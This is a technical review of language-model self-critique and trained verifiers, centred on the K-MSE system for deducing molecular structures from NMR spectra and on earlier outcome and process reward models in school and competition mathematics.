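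The models could detect some of their mistakes, since they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, but the new answers were often wrong too. Tao and colleagues also tested telling the models whether each answer was right, without revealing the correct option. GPT-4o then scored 7.4 points higher than with unaided reflection. It fixed 33.4% of its wrong answers, about the same as random guessing among the three remaining options. Two other models fixed only about 17%. Much of the benefit came from not changing right answers.

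How much revision helps therefore depends on how many right answers a model has to lose. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − A) × r − A × h,

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. For a model that is right 90% of the time, r has to be more than nine times h. For one that is right 28% of the time, as GPT-4o was on MolPuzzle, r only has to exceed about 0.4 times h. On this arithmetic, self-critique should find it easier to produce a net gain in structure elucidation than in school maths.

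Zhang tested 29 open models on up to three benchmarks each, for 82 combinations in all. Accuracy fell in 39 and held steady or rose in 43. The largest gain on GSM8K was 25.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which corrected 381 wrong answers and changed 44 right ones to wrong. But the model's initial accuracy was only 17.4%, while the closely related model in the Monte Carlo Tree Self-Refine tests scored 74.1% on the same benchmark in a single attempt. Much of the gain probably came from fixing unusually poor first answers, the same flaw that Kamoi and colleagues had found in *Self-Refine*.

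The best evidence against the sceptics comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on logic puzzles in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Checking an answer only requires substituting the values. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 60.7% to 82.9%. At most 2.1% of all answers went from right to wrong.

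The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 34.2% to 35.4%. Only two of the five models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had statistically significant gains. They started at 13.5% and 16.5%, about what random guessing would get with six or seven options, so switching answers may by itself have raised their scores. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with voting or with a second independent attempt.

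Self-critique thus works on current models when the question contains everything needed to check the answer. The results on expert questions are more relevant to chemistry. Stronger models may also gain less from self-critique, because their remaining errors are harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do.

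### A chemistry judge whose scores carry no information

Zhuang and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o-mini judges its own answers in structure elucidation. GPT-4o-mini proposed molecules in a tree search. In one version it also scored them, and in the other a small trained model scored them by comparing each molecule with the NMR spectra. Zhuang and colleagues then compared the scores with each molecule's fingerprint similarity to the true structure, since a good judge gives higher scores to molecules closer to that structure.

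The correlation was 0.53 for the trained scorer and 0.03 for GPT-4o-mini. Squaring these gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which is about 28% and 0.1% respectively. GPT-4o-mini's scores were also mostly above 0.7, even for poor molecules.

The missing correlation harms the search by leaving it without guidance. High scores alone would do no harm, because a judge that added 0.3 to every score would still rank the candidates in the same order, and the search would return the same answer.

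This is a single result from one small July 2024 model, and a different prompt might have produced a better judge. The comparison may also slightly favour the trained scorer, because fingerprints are part of its input and are also used to measure success. Even allowing for both points, 0.03 is too weak a signal to use, but this result doesn't show how well a much stronger model would judge.

### Why a model misjudges its own molecule

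Zhuang and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the model misreads the SMILES string of its own answer and so criticises a molecule it did not propose. To reduce this problem, K-MSE gives the critic a drawing of the molecule and its formula, both produced by ordinary chemistry software. Within the full system, GPT-4o-mini solved 59 of the 216 MolPuzzle problems with both aids, 51 without the drawing, 47 without the formula, and 45 without either. All four versions used the trained scorer, so the aids helped by improving the written criticism.

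Other tests also suggest that models have trouble with SMILES notation. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) presents ChemBench, a set of 2,788 chemistry questions. Some ask how many signals a molecule's NMR spectrum has, which is among the first things a judge would compare with the data. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model overall, got 22% of these right. The models saw only SMILES strings, whereas the chemists in the study saw drawings.

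The problem has since become less severe. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) tested models on ChemIQ, a benchmark of 816 questions on organic molecules. Models without a reasoning mode answered 3% to 7% correctly, while three models that reason at length before answering (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) got 50% to 57%. But Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Answers to States* that newer models still make mistakes about rings and molecular frameworks.

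Missing knowledge is another explanation. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of thiophene, a ring of four carbon atoms and one sulfur atom. Language models often mistake it for benzene, a much more common ring of six carbons. The model may even work out that the molecule has at most four ring-type carbons and one sulfur, and still answer benzene. In that case, it lacks knowledge about thiophene and has also failed to check its answer against its own count.

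GPT-4o-mini often failed an even simpler comparison, between its answer and the molecular formula stated in the prompt. Only 40 of its 216 plain step-by-step answers (18.5%) had the right formula. The other 176 had to be wrong, and checking this requires no knowledge of spectra. Eight rounds of self-refinement raised the number with the right formula to 50, while tree search with the model's own scores produced 38. GPT-4o matched the formula in 105 of its plain answers and in 108 after self-refinement.

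Models of the same generation did even worse with mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. In *How well can off-the-shelf LLMs elucidate molecular structures from mass spectra*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the formula and a step-by-step guide. At most 0.02% of the answers had the right formula, and no model identified any molecule exactly. In a sample output, the model had to list ten candidates for C4H11N, which has four carbon atoms, but two of its ten strings have five carbons, and three of the molecules appear twice in different spellings.

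The last explanation is leniency, as Zhuang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's high scores likely come from a bias towards approving its own work. They don't report having it score another model's molecules, which would help show whether it favours its own work or approves molecules in general. Leniency also can't easily explain why the scores were unrelated to similarity, unless it raised nearly all of them to the same level. The formula results suggest a simpler explanation, that the model often could not tell what was wrong with a molecule.

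### Self-critique on 216 molecules

Zhuang and colleagues also ran standard self-critique methods on MolPuzzle without K-MSE's additions. Self-refinement and tree search ran for eight rounds, and voting used eight answers. The table converts their accuracy figures into exact matches out of 216.

| Method | Llama-3.2-11B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answer | 3 | 8 | 60 |
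| Self-refinement | 5 | 15 | 54 |
| Tree search with self-assigned scores | 1 | 15 | 61 |
| Debate between copies | 2 | 17 | 67 |
| Voting | 4 | 18 | 75 |

Zhuang and colleagues say that relying on self-correction can amplify errors, and cite Llama's losses. But Llama fell from three molecules to one under tree search, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's loss of six under self-refinement is also weak evidence of harm. It would be significant on the usual test for paired results only if refinement had spoiled six right answers and repaired no wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini's gain of seven would be significant on the same test only if refinement had spoiled at most one right answer.

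Even so, the results are disappointing for self-critique. GPT-4o began with 156 wrong answers and only 60 right ones, so it had far more answers to repair than to spoil. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how many answers changed in each direction, but the total implies that refinement spoiled six more than it repaired. If it spoiled 12 of the 60 right answers, for example, it repaired only 6 of the 156 wrong ones.

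Voting, which picks the most repeated answer without any judgement of the chemistry, did better than every form of self-critique on both GPT models. With GPT-4o, it found 21 more molecules than self-refinement did, so the right molecule was often among the answers that GPT-4o could produce.

The critics in these baselines had neither the drawing nor the formula of the proposed molecule, so some of their failures may come from misread SMILES. Zhuang and colleagues also did not report self-critique results for o1, the strongest model they used, which solved 160 of the 216 with step-by-step prompting alone.

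### Confidence and correctness in chemistry

A judge can still be useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence would be correct. A laboratory could then accept the confident answers and have a chemist look at the rest.

On a subset of 236 ChemBench questions, o1-preview scored almost twice as high as the best of 19 chemists. Mirza and colleagues also asked some of the top models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, as Heidenreich explains in *A Benchmark Resource for Chemistry-Focused LLM Evaluation*, and found that the models gave overconfident predictions. The chemists hesitated more often and questioned their own conclusions, according to the University of Jena's *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*. The models thus outperformed the experts on chemistry questions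 but were worse at recognising their own mistakes. Most ChemBench questions are multiple-choice, however, so the result may not apply exactly to proposing a structure.

Calibration was still uneven among the leading models of 2026. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on general questions using the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident errors are penalized most. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true odds of being right.

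A program can read the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words instead of asking the model how sure it is. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ChemAU*, found that these probabilities can mislead in chemistry too. In their example, a model must calculate the number of moles in 80 grams of yellow prussiate of potash, which is potassium ferrocyanide. The model mistakes it for potassium ferricyanide, a different compound. Its score for the wrong name rises from 0.72 in the first step of the reasoning to 0.81 in the second and 1.0 in the third. Liu and colleagues think that once the model has used an unfamiliar term, it comes to treat the term as part of the topic. A critic that relied on these scores would be less likely to flag the mistake each time it appeared.

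Liu and colleagues correct for this by treating early steps as less certain. The uncertainty of step i in a chain of L steps is

U = max(−log p) + α(L − i),

where p is the probability of each word or word fragment in the step, so that the least likely one sets the value, and α is a constant. In a chain of three steps, the first gets an extra 2α, the second α and the third nothing. When U passes a threshold, the program sends that step to a small model that Liu and colleagues trained on chemistry. The general model then continues its reasoning from the corrected facts.

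## A trained molecule–spectrum scorer as the reward in tree search

K-MSE uses a small model to score every molecule that the language model proposes, whereas the small chemistry model in ChemAU corrects facts that the general model seems unsure of. The language model in K-MSE still reads the spectra, suggests structures and criticises them. It needs no further training, so K-MSE can be added to any language model that accepts images. K-MSE also includes a list of common molecular fragments, which Zhuang and colleagues call a knowledge base, and a tree search that connects all the parts.

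One MolPuzzle problem, which Zhuang and colleagues print in full, gives the formula C6H10O3. The carbon spectrum has lines at 9.1, 27.8 and 170.5 ppm, each labelled as two carbons. The proton spectrum has a triplet at 1.06 ppm for six hydrogens and a quartet at 2.50 ppm for four. The answer is propanoic anhydride, CCC(=O)OC(=O)CC, which has identical halves on either side of an oxygen atom.

### How the scorer reads a molecule and a spectrum

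The scorer converts the molecule into a list of 256 numbers, and the two NMR spectra into another list of the same length. Such a list is an embedding. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings *u* and *v*:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

This is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The molecule's embedding takes three steps.

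1. RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, turns the SMILES string into a graph in which atoms are the nodes and bonds are the edges. A graph neural network with five layers and a width of 300 then processes it. Each layer updates an atom's numbers using those of the atoms bonded to it, so after five layers they reflect everything up to five bonds away.
2. RDKit also computes three fingerprints of the molecule: Morgan and RDK, with 1,024 entries each, and MACCS, with 167. Two ordinary neural-network layers compress these 2,215 entries to 300 numbers.
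3. Two more layers combine the results of the first two steps into the final 256 numbers.

The scorer represents each measured value in a spectrum as a token from a small vocabulary, with 2,500 tokens for carbon shifts, 1,500 for hydrogen shifts, 75 for splitting patterns and 200 for coupling constants (the spacing between the lines of a split signal, in hertz). The paper doesn't state the step sizes for the shifts, but 0.1 ppm for carbon and 0.01 ppm for hydrogen would fit the precision of the data and cover 0 to 250 ppm and 0 to 15 ppm, respectively.

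Each token has its own learned vector. A carbon atom's vector comes from its shift alone. A hydrogen's is the sum of three vectors:

e = E(shift) + E(splitting) + E(coupling).

In the example, every hydrogen in the triplet gets the vector E(1.06) + E(t) + E(7.3). The equations use one vector per atom, not one per peak, so propanoic anhydride gives 6 carbon vectors and 10 hydrogen vectors. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, processes the 16 vectors together. It has two layers and a width of 256.

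The scorer therefore receives the chemical shifts that distinguish ethyl acetate from methyl propanoate, which the counting checks do not use. But 2.04 ppm and 2.05 ppm are separate tokens, and the network has to learn from examples that they mean nearly the same thing. The scorer receives neither the infrared spectrum nor the molecular formula, so only the language model can use those. Its input also includes the number of carbons behind each line, which MolPuzzle's text supplies but a routine measured carbon spectrum does not reliably give.

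Zhuang and colleagues do not give the scorer's learning rate, its batch size, or how the transformer's 16 outputs become a single embedding. Averaging them would be a common choice. For anyone rebuilding the scorer, the best place to look for these details is the group's released code.

### What the training teaches

Zhuang and colleagues took 9,000 molecules from ZINC, a public database of purchasable compounds, and simulated their NMR spectra with nmrdb. They set aside another 200 molecules for validation. They trained for 100 passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. The sample is a tiny fraction of ZINC, which held over 230 million compounds according to *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020).

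The method is contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. In a batch of B molecules, each molecule has one matching spectrum and B − 1 spectra that belong to other molecules. Write s(i, k) for the similarity between molecule i and spectrum k. For each molecule i, define

P = exp(s(i, i) / τ)

W = the sum, over every other k in the batch, of exp(s(i, k) / τ) + exp(s(k, i) / τ).

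P measures how well the molecule matches its own spectrum. W measures how well it matches the other spectra, and how well its own spectrum matches the other molecules. The loss to minimise is the sum over the batch of

−ln( P / (P + W) ).

Training lowers this loss by moving matching embeddings closer together and mismatched ones farther apart. The temperature τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. Zhuang and colleagues used τ = 0.07, so raising a similarity by 0.1 multiplies its term by about 4.2. With τ = 1, the factor would be only 1.1.

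The loss printed in the K-MSE paper omits the logarithm and leaves P out of the denominator, which gives −P / W. This is probably a slip, because Zhuang and colleagues name the standard loss and cite its source, *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), which uses both the logarithm and the full denominator. In the standard version, the push to improve a pair is proportional to W / (P + W), so it fades once the pair matches well. Under the printed formula, it would be proportional to P / W, so training would concentrate on the pairs that already match best.

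The loss only requires the scorer to pick out the right spectrum from those in the batch. The other molecules in the batch are random compounds, and most will have a different formula, so the scorer can often succeed with coarse features such as the number of carbons or the presence of an aromatic ring. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found a similar problem with images. Two crops of one photograph usually share the same colours, so the network could match them by colour alone. Randomly changing the colours removed this shortcut, and the network then learned much more useful features.

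A chemistry search needs finer distinctions than that, because the formula is known and the serious candidates are all isomers. *A large-scale foundation model enables simulation-to-real adaptation* (2026) describes UltraNMR, a model with a harder second stage of training. Its developers grouped a database of simulated spectra by molecular formula, then trained the model to pick the right molecule's fingerprint over those of its isomers. K-MSE's scorer had no such training, so any ability it has to separate close isomers came from a task that seldom required it.

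A scorer that can make only coarse distinctions is still useful when the language model is weak. GPT-4o-mini usually got even the formula wrong, and a scorer trained on random compounds should detect many of those errors. This may partly explain why the scorer's scores tracked similarity to the true structure so much better than GPT-4o-mini's own scores did.

The scorer is trained only to score some molecule–spectrum pairs higher than others, so its scores are most useful for ranking candidates against the same spectrum. A score of 0.62, for example, does not mean that a candidate has a 62% chance of being right.

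Like K-MSE, *DiffNMR* (2025) uses contrastive training to match spectra with molecules, but it holds the molecule encoder fixed and trains only the spectrum encoder. The resulting embeddings guide a model that generates molecules directly, and can also be used to look up known molecules from a spectrum. K-MSE also uses its scorer for lookup.

### The base of 593 substructures

The substructure base is meant to remind the language model of less common fragments, such as the thiophene ring, which it tends to mistake for benzene. Zhuang and colleagues extracted the fragments from a database of drug-like molecules using two rules. The first finds each ring, merges rings that share two or more atoms, and adds the atoms directly attached. The second takes each carbon outside a ring together with every atom within two bonds, and discards the fragment if any of it belongs to a ring. For example,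 starting from a CH2 carbon in propanoic anhydride, the second rule gives CCC(=O)O, an ethyl group attached to a C(=O)O unit. They kept the 593 fragments that occurred at least 1,000 times.

Zhuang and colleagues say their fragments come from over 4 million molecules in the MOSES database. But according to *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, MOSES has 1.94 million, filtered from a ZINC collection of 4.6 million, so they may have used the larger collection. The choice affects which fragments can appear, because MOSES excludes charged atoms, rings of more than eight atoms, and every element except carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen, sulfur, fluorine, chlorine and bromine. So a fragment base built from MOSES would have no fragments containing silicon, phosphorus or iodine.

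GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of each fragment in plain English. Because the model can misread SMILES, the prompt also contained a drawing, the fragment's formula, and a list of facts from RDKit, such as "Ring 1, has size, 5". The model described thiophene as having a single aromatic ring of four carbons and one sulfur, and no C=O carbons. Zhuang and colleagues checked some of the descriptions by hand and found them accurate, but don't report how many they checked or an error rate.

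Before the search starts, the scorer selects fragments to show the language model. It embeds the measured spectra and all 593 fragments, ranks the fragments by cosine similarity, and keeps the top one for Llama-3.2-11B and GPT-4o-mini or the top two for GPT-4o and o1. These go into the prompt after the question, with a warning that the molecule may contain none of them.

Using the scorer to find fragments is slightly odd, because it was trained to match whole molecules with their spectra. A fragment accounts for only some of the peaks, and the training did not reward partial matches. The scorer still found relevant fragments more often than a text search based on GPT-4o-mini's description of the molecule.

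### One round of search

The first prompt contains the formula, both NMR spectra as text, the infrared spectrum as an image, and the retrieved fragments. It asks the model to reason step by step and finish with a SMILES string. That answer becomes the root of the tree. K-MSE then runs eight rounds, or two when the model is o1, each with the four steps of Monte Carlo tree search.

**Selection.** The program picks the answer with the highest UCT value, using the formula from Zhang and colleagues' older system, Monte Carlo Tree Self-Refine. The UCT value is the answer's value Q plus a bonus of c √((ln N(parent) + 1) / (N(a) + ε)), where N counts visits. Zhuang and colleagues set c to 1 and ε to 0.1. Once an answer has two rewrites directly below it, the program no longer selects it. The older system compares all eligible answers in the tree at once instead of working down from the top. The K-MSE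 paper doesn't say whether its program does the same.

In the expansion step, the language model first criticises the selected answer. It is prompted to be a strict critic, trust the NMR data, and not suggest a correction. It must check the reading of the spectra, compare the proposed formula with the known one, and check whether the proposed structure has the right numbers of each kind of carbon and hydrogen. It gets a drawing and the formula of the proposed molecule, both from RDKit. The model then gets a second prompt to write a new answer, which must be based on the critique and differ from the current answer.

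In the evaluation step, the scorer computes the cosine similarity between the new molecule and the measured spectra. This number is the new answer's reward and its starting Q value.

**Backpropagation.** The program moves the parent's value halfway towards the new answer's value:

Q(parent) = 0.5 × Q(new answer) + 0.5 × Q(parent).

It then does the same for the parent's parent, and so on up to the top.

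Suppose that in the example the language model first proposes ethyl acetoacetate, CCOC(=O)CC(C)=O. It has the right formula, but its six carbons are all different and the spectrum has only three lines. The scorer gives it 0.40 (the scores in this example are invented). The critic flags the mismatch, and the model then proposes propanoic anhydride, which the scorer gives 0.62. The value of the first answer rises to 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.51.

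If the two answers had been lower in the tree, under a top answer with a value of 0.30, the change would also have raised that value to 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.405.

In K-MSE, a parent's value depends on its latest rewrite, rather than on its best one as in Monte Carlo Tree Self-Refine. A parent at 0.40 that gets rewrites scoring 0.62 and then 0.20 ends at 0.355. If the rewrites arrive in the opposite order, it ends at 0.46. In Monte Carlo Tree Self-Refine, it would end at 0.51 in either order if the parent is not rescored. K-MSE's values therefore depend partly on the order of the rewrites, which could mislead the search when a good one comes first.

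The final choice avoids this problem. After the last round, the program returns the answer with the highest original score from the scorer, not the highest averaged value. This also preserves right answers that later rewrites replace. The rewriting prompt requires a different answer every time, so a model that has found propanoic anhydride must change it in the next rewrite. A simple chain of revisions that returned the last answer would lose the right molecule, but the tree keeps it, and the program returns it if the scorer ranks it first.

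K-MSE does not give the critic the score. The score can show that one molecule fits better than another, but not which peak is wrong. The language model writes all the feedback, so K-MSE still relies on self-critique to find specific faults, aided by a drawing and a formula.

Zhuang and colleagues set the language model's temperature (a different temperature from τ) to zero, so it always chooses the most likely next word. This may waste some of the rounds, because the prompts for the second critique and rewrite of an answer appear to be the same as for the first. The second rewrite should therefore come out much like the first, apart from small irregularities in how hosted models run. The paper doesn't report how many distinct molecules a typical tree contained.

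### How much the score steers the search

Suppose the first answer now gets a second rewrite, methyl 3-oxopentanoate, which also has the formula C6H10O3. The scorer gives it 0.48. The first answer has two rewrites and is no longer eligible, so the program must choose between propanoic anhydride at 0.62 and methyl 3-oxopentanoate at 0.48.

The paper doesn't define a visit exactly. If the program counts one for each answer and one for every later answer beneath it, the parent has three visits and the two siblings have one each. Both siblings get the same bonus:

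√((ln 3 + 1) / (1 + 0.1)) = 1.38.

The totals are 2.00 and 1.86, so the program picks propanoic anhydride. When two siblings have equal visits, only their scores can separate them. A lenient judge that gave both 0.80 would tie them at 2.18, and the program would have to choose arbitrarily.

In the next round, the model rewrites propanoic anhydride into another molecule, which the scorer gives 0.55. Propanoic anhydride's value falls to 0.585, and its visit count rises to two. The table shows the next selection.

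| Answer | Value | Visits | Parent's visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propanoic anhydride | 0.585 | 2 | 4 | 1.07 | 1.65 |
| Methyl 3-oxopentanoate | 0.48 | 1 | 4 | 1.47 | 1.95 |
| The newest rewrite | 0.55 | 1 | 2 | 1.24 | 1.79 |

The program now picks methyl 3-oxopentanoate, which has the lowest value of the three. Its bonus is 0.41 larger than that of propanoic anhydride, so the search would have stayed with propanoic anhydride only if that molecule's value had been more than 0.41 above methyl 3-oxopentanoate's. A judge that gave every answer 0.80 would have led to the same choice, with totals of 1.87, 2.27 and 2.04.

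This suggests that the visit bonus often outweighs the scores in K-MSE, and that the scorer may matter most when choosing the final answer. This is an inference from the formula and settings, and Zhuang and colleagues did not test it. It would be wrong if the scores of competing answers usually differed by half a point or more. But with eight rounds and at most two rewrites per answer, the tree holds only nine answers, and the search has little time to return to the best of them. When o1 is the model, the tree holds at most three answers, so the scores have little selection to guide.

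The scale of the scores is part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues asked their model for scores from −100 to 100. With c = 1, a bonus of one or two points would rarely change the order of such scores. Cosine similarities, however, can differ by at most 2. In the example, the search would prefer propanoic anhydride to its sibling only if c were below about 0.26.

A direct test would be to run the search with random selection and use the scorer only to choose the final answer. If accuracy hardly fell, K-MSE would be closer to best-of-N with revised answers than to a guided search. Zhuang and colleagues replaced the scorer with GPT-4o-mini's own scores, but this changed both the selection during search and the final choice, so we can't separate their effects.

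### Results on MolPuzzle

K-MSE raised exact-match accuracy over that of a single step-by-step answer for all four language models that Zhuang and colleagues tried. The numbers in brackets are molecules out of 216.

| Model | Exact match, plain | Exact match, K-MSE | Right formula | Morgan similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 1.4% (3) | 11.1% (24) | 6.0% → 14.3% | 0.163 → 0.298 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.7% (8) | 27.3% (59) | 18.5% → 41.2% | 0.260 → 0.470 |
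| GPT-4o | 27.8% (60) | 57.8% (125) | 48.6% → 71.1% | 0.493 → 0.707 |
| o1 | 74.1% (160) | 78.7% (170) | 90.3% → 92.3% | 0.833 → 0.868 |

The gains on the two GPT-4o models are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini with K-MSE solved nearly the same number of molecules as plain GPT-4o, a much larger model. On GPT-4o, the best older method, voting over eight answers, solved 75 molecules, 50 fewer than K-MSE. None of the older methods had the fragments, or the drawing and formula of the proposed molecule, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole system rather than the scorer alone.

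Only part of the improvement came from getting the formula right more often. Among answers with the right formula, the share that were exactly right rose from 57% to 81% for GPT-4o and from 20% to 66% for GPT-4o-mini. K-MSE thus also made the models better at choosing among molecules with the same atoms, although these figures don't show which part of the system was responsible.

GPT-4o's final answers still had the wrong formula 28.9% of the time. The program returns the highest-scoring molecule without first discarding those with the wrong formula. Adding that check would take almost no extra work, but it would help only when the tree also contained an answer with the right formula.

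With K-MSE, o1 got ten more molecules right. On the usual test for paired results, that gain is statistically significant only if K-MSE turned no more than five of o1's correct answers into wrong ones, and Zhuang and colleagues don't report that number. They also didn't test voting on o1, so a vote over three answers might have done as well.

Zhuang and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that weak models can't make full use of K-MSE, while o1 is already close to the ceiling. The ceiling doesn't fully explain o1's smaller gain, because K-MSE eliminated about 42% of GPT-4o's errors but only 18% of o1's. Another likely reason is that o1 had only two rounds of search instead of eight. Its remaining errors may also have been harder for the model to repair or for the scorer to detect.

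### Cost and stated limits

K-MSE calls the language model once for the first answer, then twice per round for the critique and the rewrite. This makes 17 calls per problem with eight rounds and five with two rounds, compared with one for plain step-by-step prompting.

Zhuang and colleagues found that K-MSE, run on GPT-4o-mini, used fewer tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per problem than either Self-Refine or Monte Carlo Tree Self-Refine when all three ran for eight rounds. They present the amounts only in a chart, without exact figures or prices. The saving over Monte Carlo Tree Self-Refine makes sense because that method also uses the language model to produce its scores, whereas K-MSE uses a small network that needs negligible computation by comparison. The token counts leave out the one-time work of simulating spectra, training the scorer and writing the fragment descriptions.

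Zhuang and colleagues name two main limits. The first is that K-MSE depends on its underlying language model, since it can only score molecules that the model proposes. They say the shortage of public spectral data makes it hard to train a more specialised model instead. The second is that they tested K-MSE only on MolPuzzle, which they concede is small and may not reflect the difficulty of real laboratory problems. They plan to collect more varied data and to train language models to reason for longer. The scorer also learned only from simulated spectra, a limit they do not discuss.

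### Newer models without a trained scorer

*MAST*, from 2026, also combines fragments with a tree search, as the K-MSE paper does, but replaces the general language model with a diffusion model, which builds a molecule by gradually removing noise. Its tree search is meant to save computation by not generating every candidate from scratch.

General language models have meanwhile become much better at proposing structures unaided. In *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation*, an Anthropic report, Kamber (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the NMR peaks and exact mass of 15 compounds from recent chemistry preprints. The model had three attempts at each compound and could list up to three candidates per attempt. It found the eight simpler compounds on every attempt. For the seven more complex ones, Kamber also supplied the starting material of the reaction, and the model found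 four of them on all three attempts and the other three on two. The set is small and the starting material is a strong hint, but the model used no scorer or search.

Espejo Morales and colleagues also used newer models without further training, and relied on their four rule checks instead of a scorer. With Kimi K2.6, an open model, their system identified 80.9% of 236 simple teaching compounds, 71.1% of 15 small molecules, and 20.6% of 34 drug-like ones. These figures can't be compared directly with K-MSE's because they come from measured spectra in other collections.

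The system ranked the right molecule among its first five candidates in 90.0%, 77.8% and 29.1% of cases on the three sets. A perfect scorer that only reordered those five would have put the right molecule first about 7 to 9 percentage points more often on each set. For most of the drug-like molecules, the right structure was not among the five, so a scorer could help there only by guiding the search to new candidates.

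## Trained verifiers in mathematics and general reasoning

Several years before K-MSE, researchers were training separate models to identify a language model's correct answers to math problems. This work provides most of the evidence that a trained verifier beats voting or self-critique, and some evidence of where that advantage disappears.

### A verifier for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, the school maths benchmark that many studies of self-critique later used. They worked with two sizes of GPT-3, one with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 175 billion. They built the verifier in three steps:

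1. They trained a language model briefly on worked solutions, stopping while its answers were still varied.
2. The model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. A second model learned to predict those marks from the problem and the solution.

At test time, the first model generated 100 solutions and the program returned the one that the verifier scored highest, a method known as best-of-N with an outcome reward model. The 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than the 175-billion-parameter model without one, so adding the verifier helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. When there were few training problems, the verifier gave no benefit.

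The second step trains the verifier on the language model's own mistakes, which are the ones it will later have to detect. K-MSE instead trained its scorer with random molecules as the wrong examples.

Accuracy rose as the verifier ranked more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. A larger set is more likely to include a correct solution, but also a wrong one that the verifier overrates. Letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer improved accuracy further. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions, and about 30 with 3,200. A K-MSE tree holds only nine answers, but with a weaker scorer, accuracy could start to fall at far fewer than 400.

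Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. They suggest that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues instead of checking a solution thoroughly.

### Scoring the answer or the steps

A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. A model correctly worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied to get 12. Because the answer is right, an outcome reward model learns to score this solution highly. A process reward model learns from labels on each step, and those labels would mark the nonsensical step as wrong.

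*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of outcome scorers and process scorers. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions to each GSM8K problem. Voting gave a wrong final answer on 22.3% of problems, the outcome scorer on 14.8% and the process scorer on 14.1%. The difference between the two scorers is only about nine of the 1,319 test problems.

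Among solutions with the right final answer, the scorers also reduced the share containing a faulty step, from 11.4% under voting to 4.4% with the outcome scorer and 3.5% with the process scorer. The human raters disagreed too often to establish a real difference between the last two figures.

More surprisingly, the outcome scorer's predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but agreed only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer itself. They warn that this may be particular to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

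*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with far more labels and the harder MATH benchmark. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model built on GPT-4, stopping at the first error in each. Most of the solutions they saw were wrong ones that the current scorer had rated highly, because these show where the scorer makes mistakes. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

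The finished scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities. A solution whose three steps score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 gets 0.38, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the scorer picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both voting and an outcome scorer, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. The outcome scorer was slightly better than voting.

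The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not fully controlled. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small scorers on identical solutions, using their large process scorer in place of human labellers. Small scorers trained with step labels did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference because their step labels covered only 1,560 solutions.

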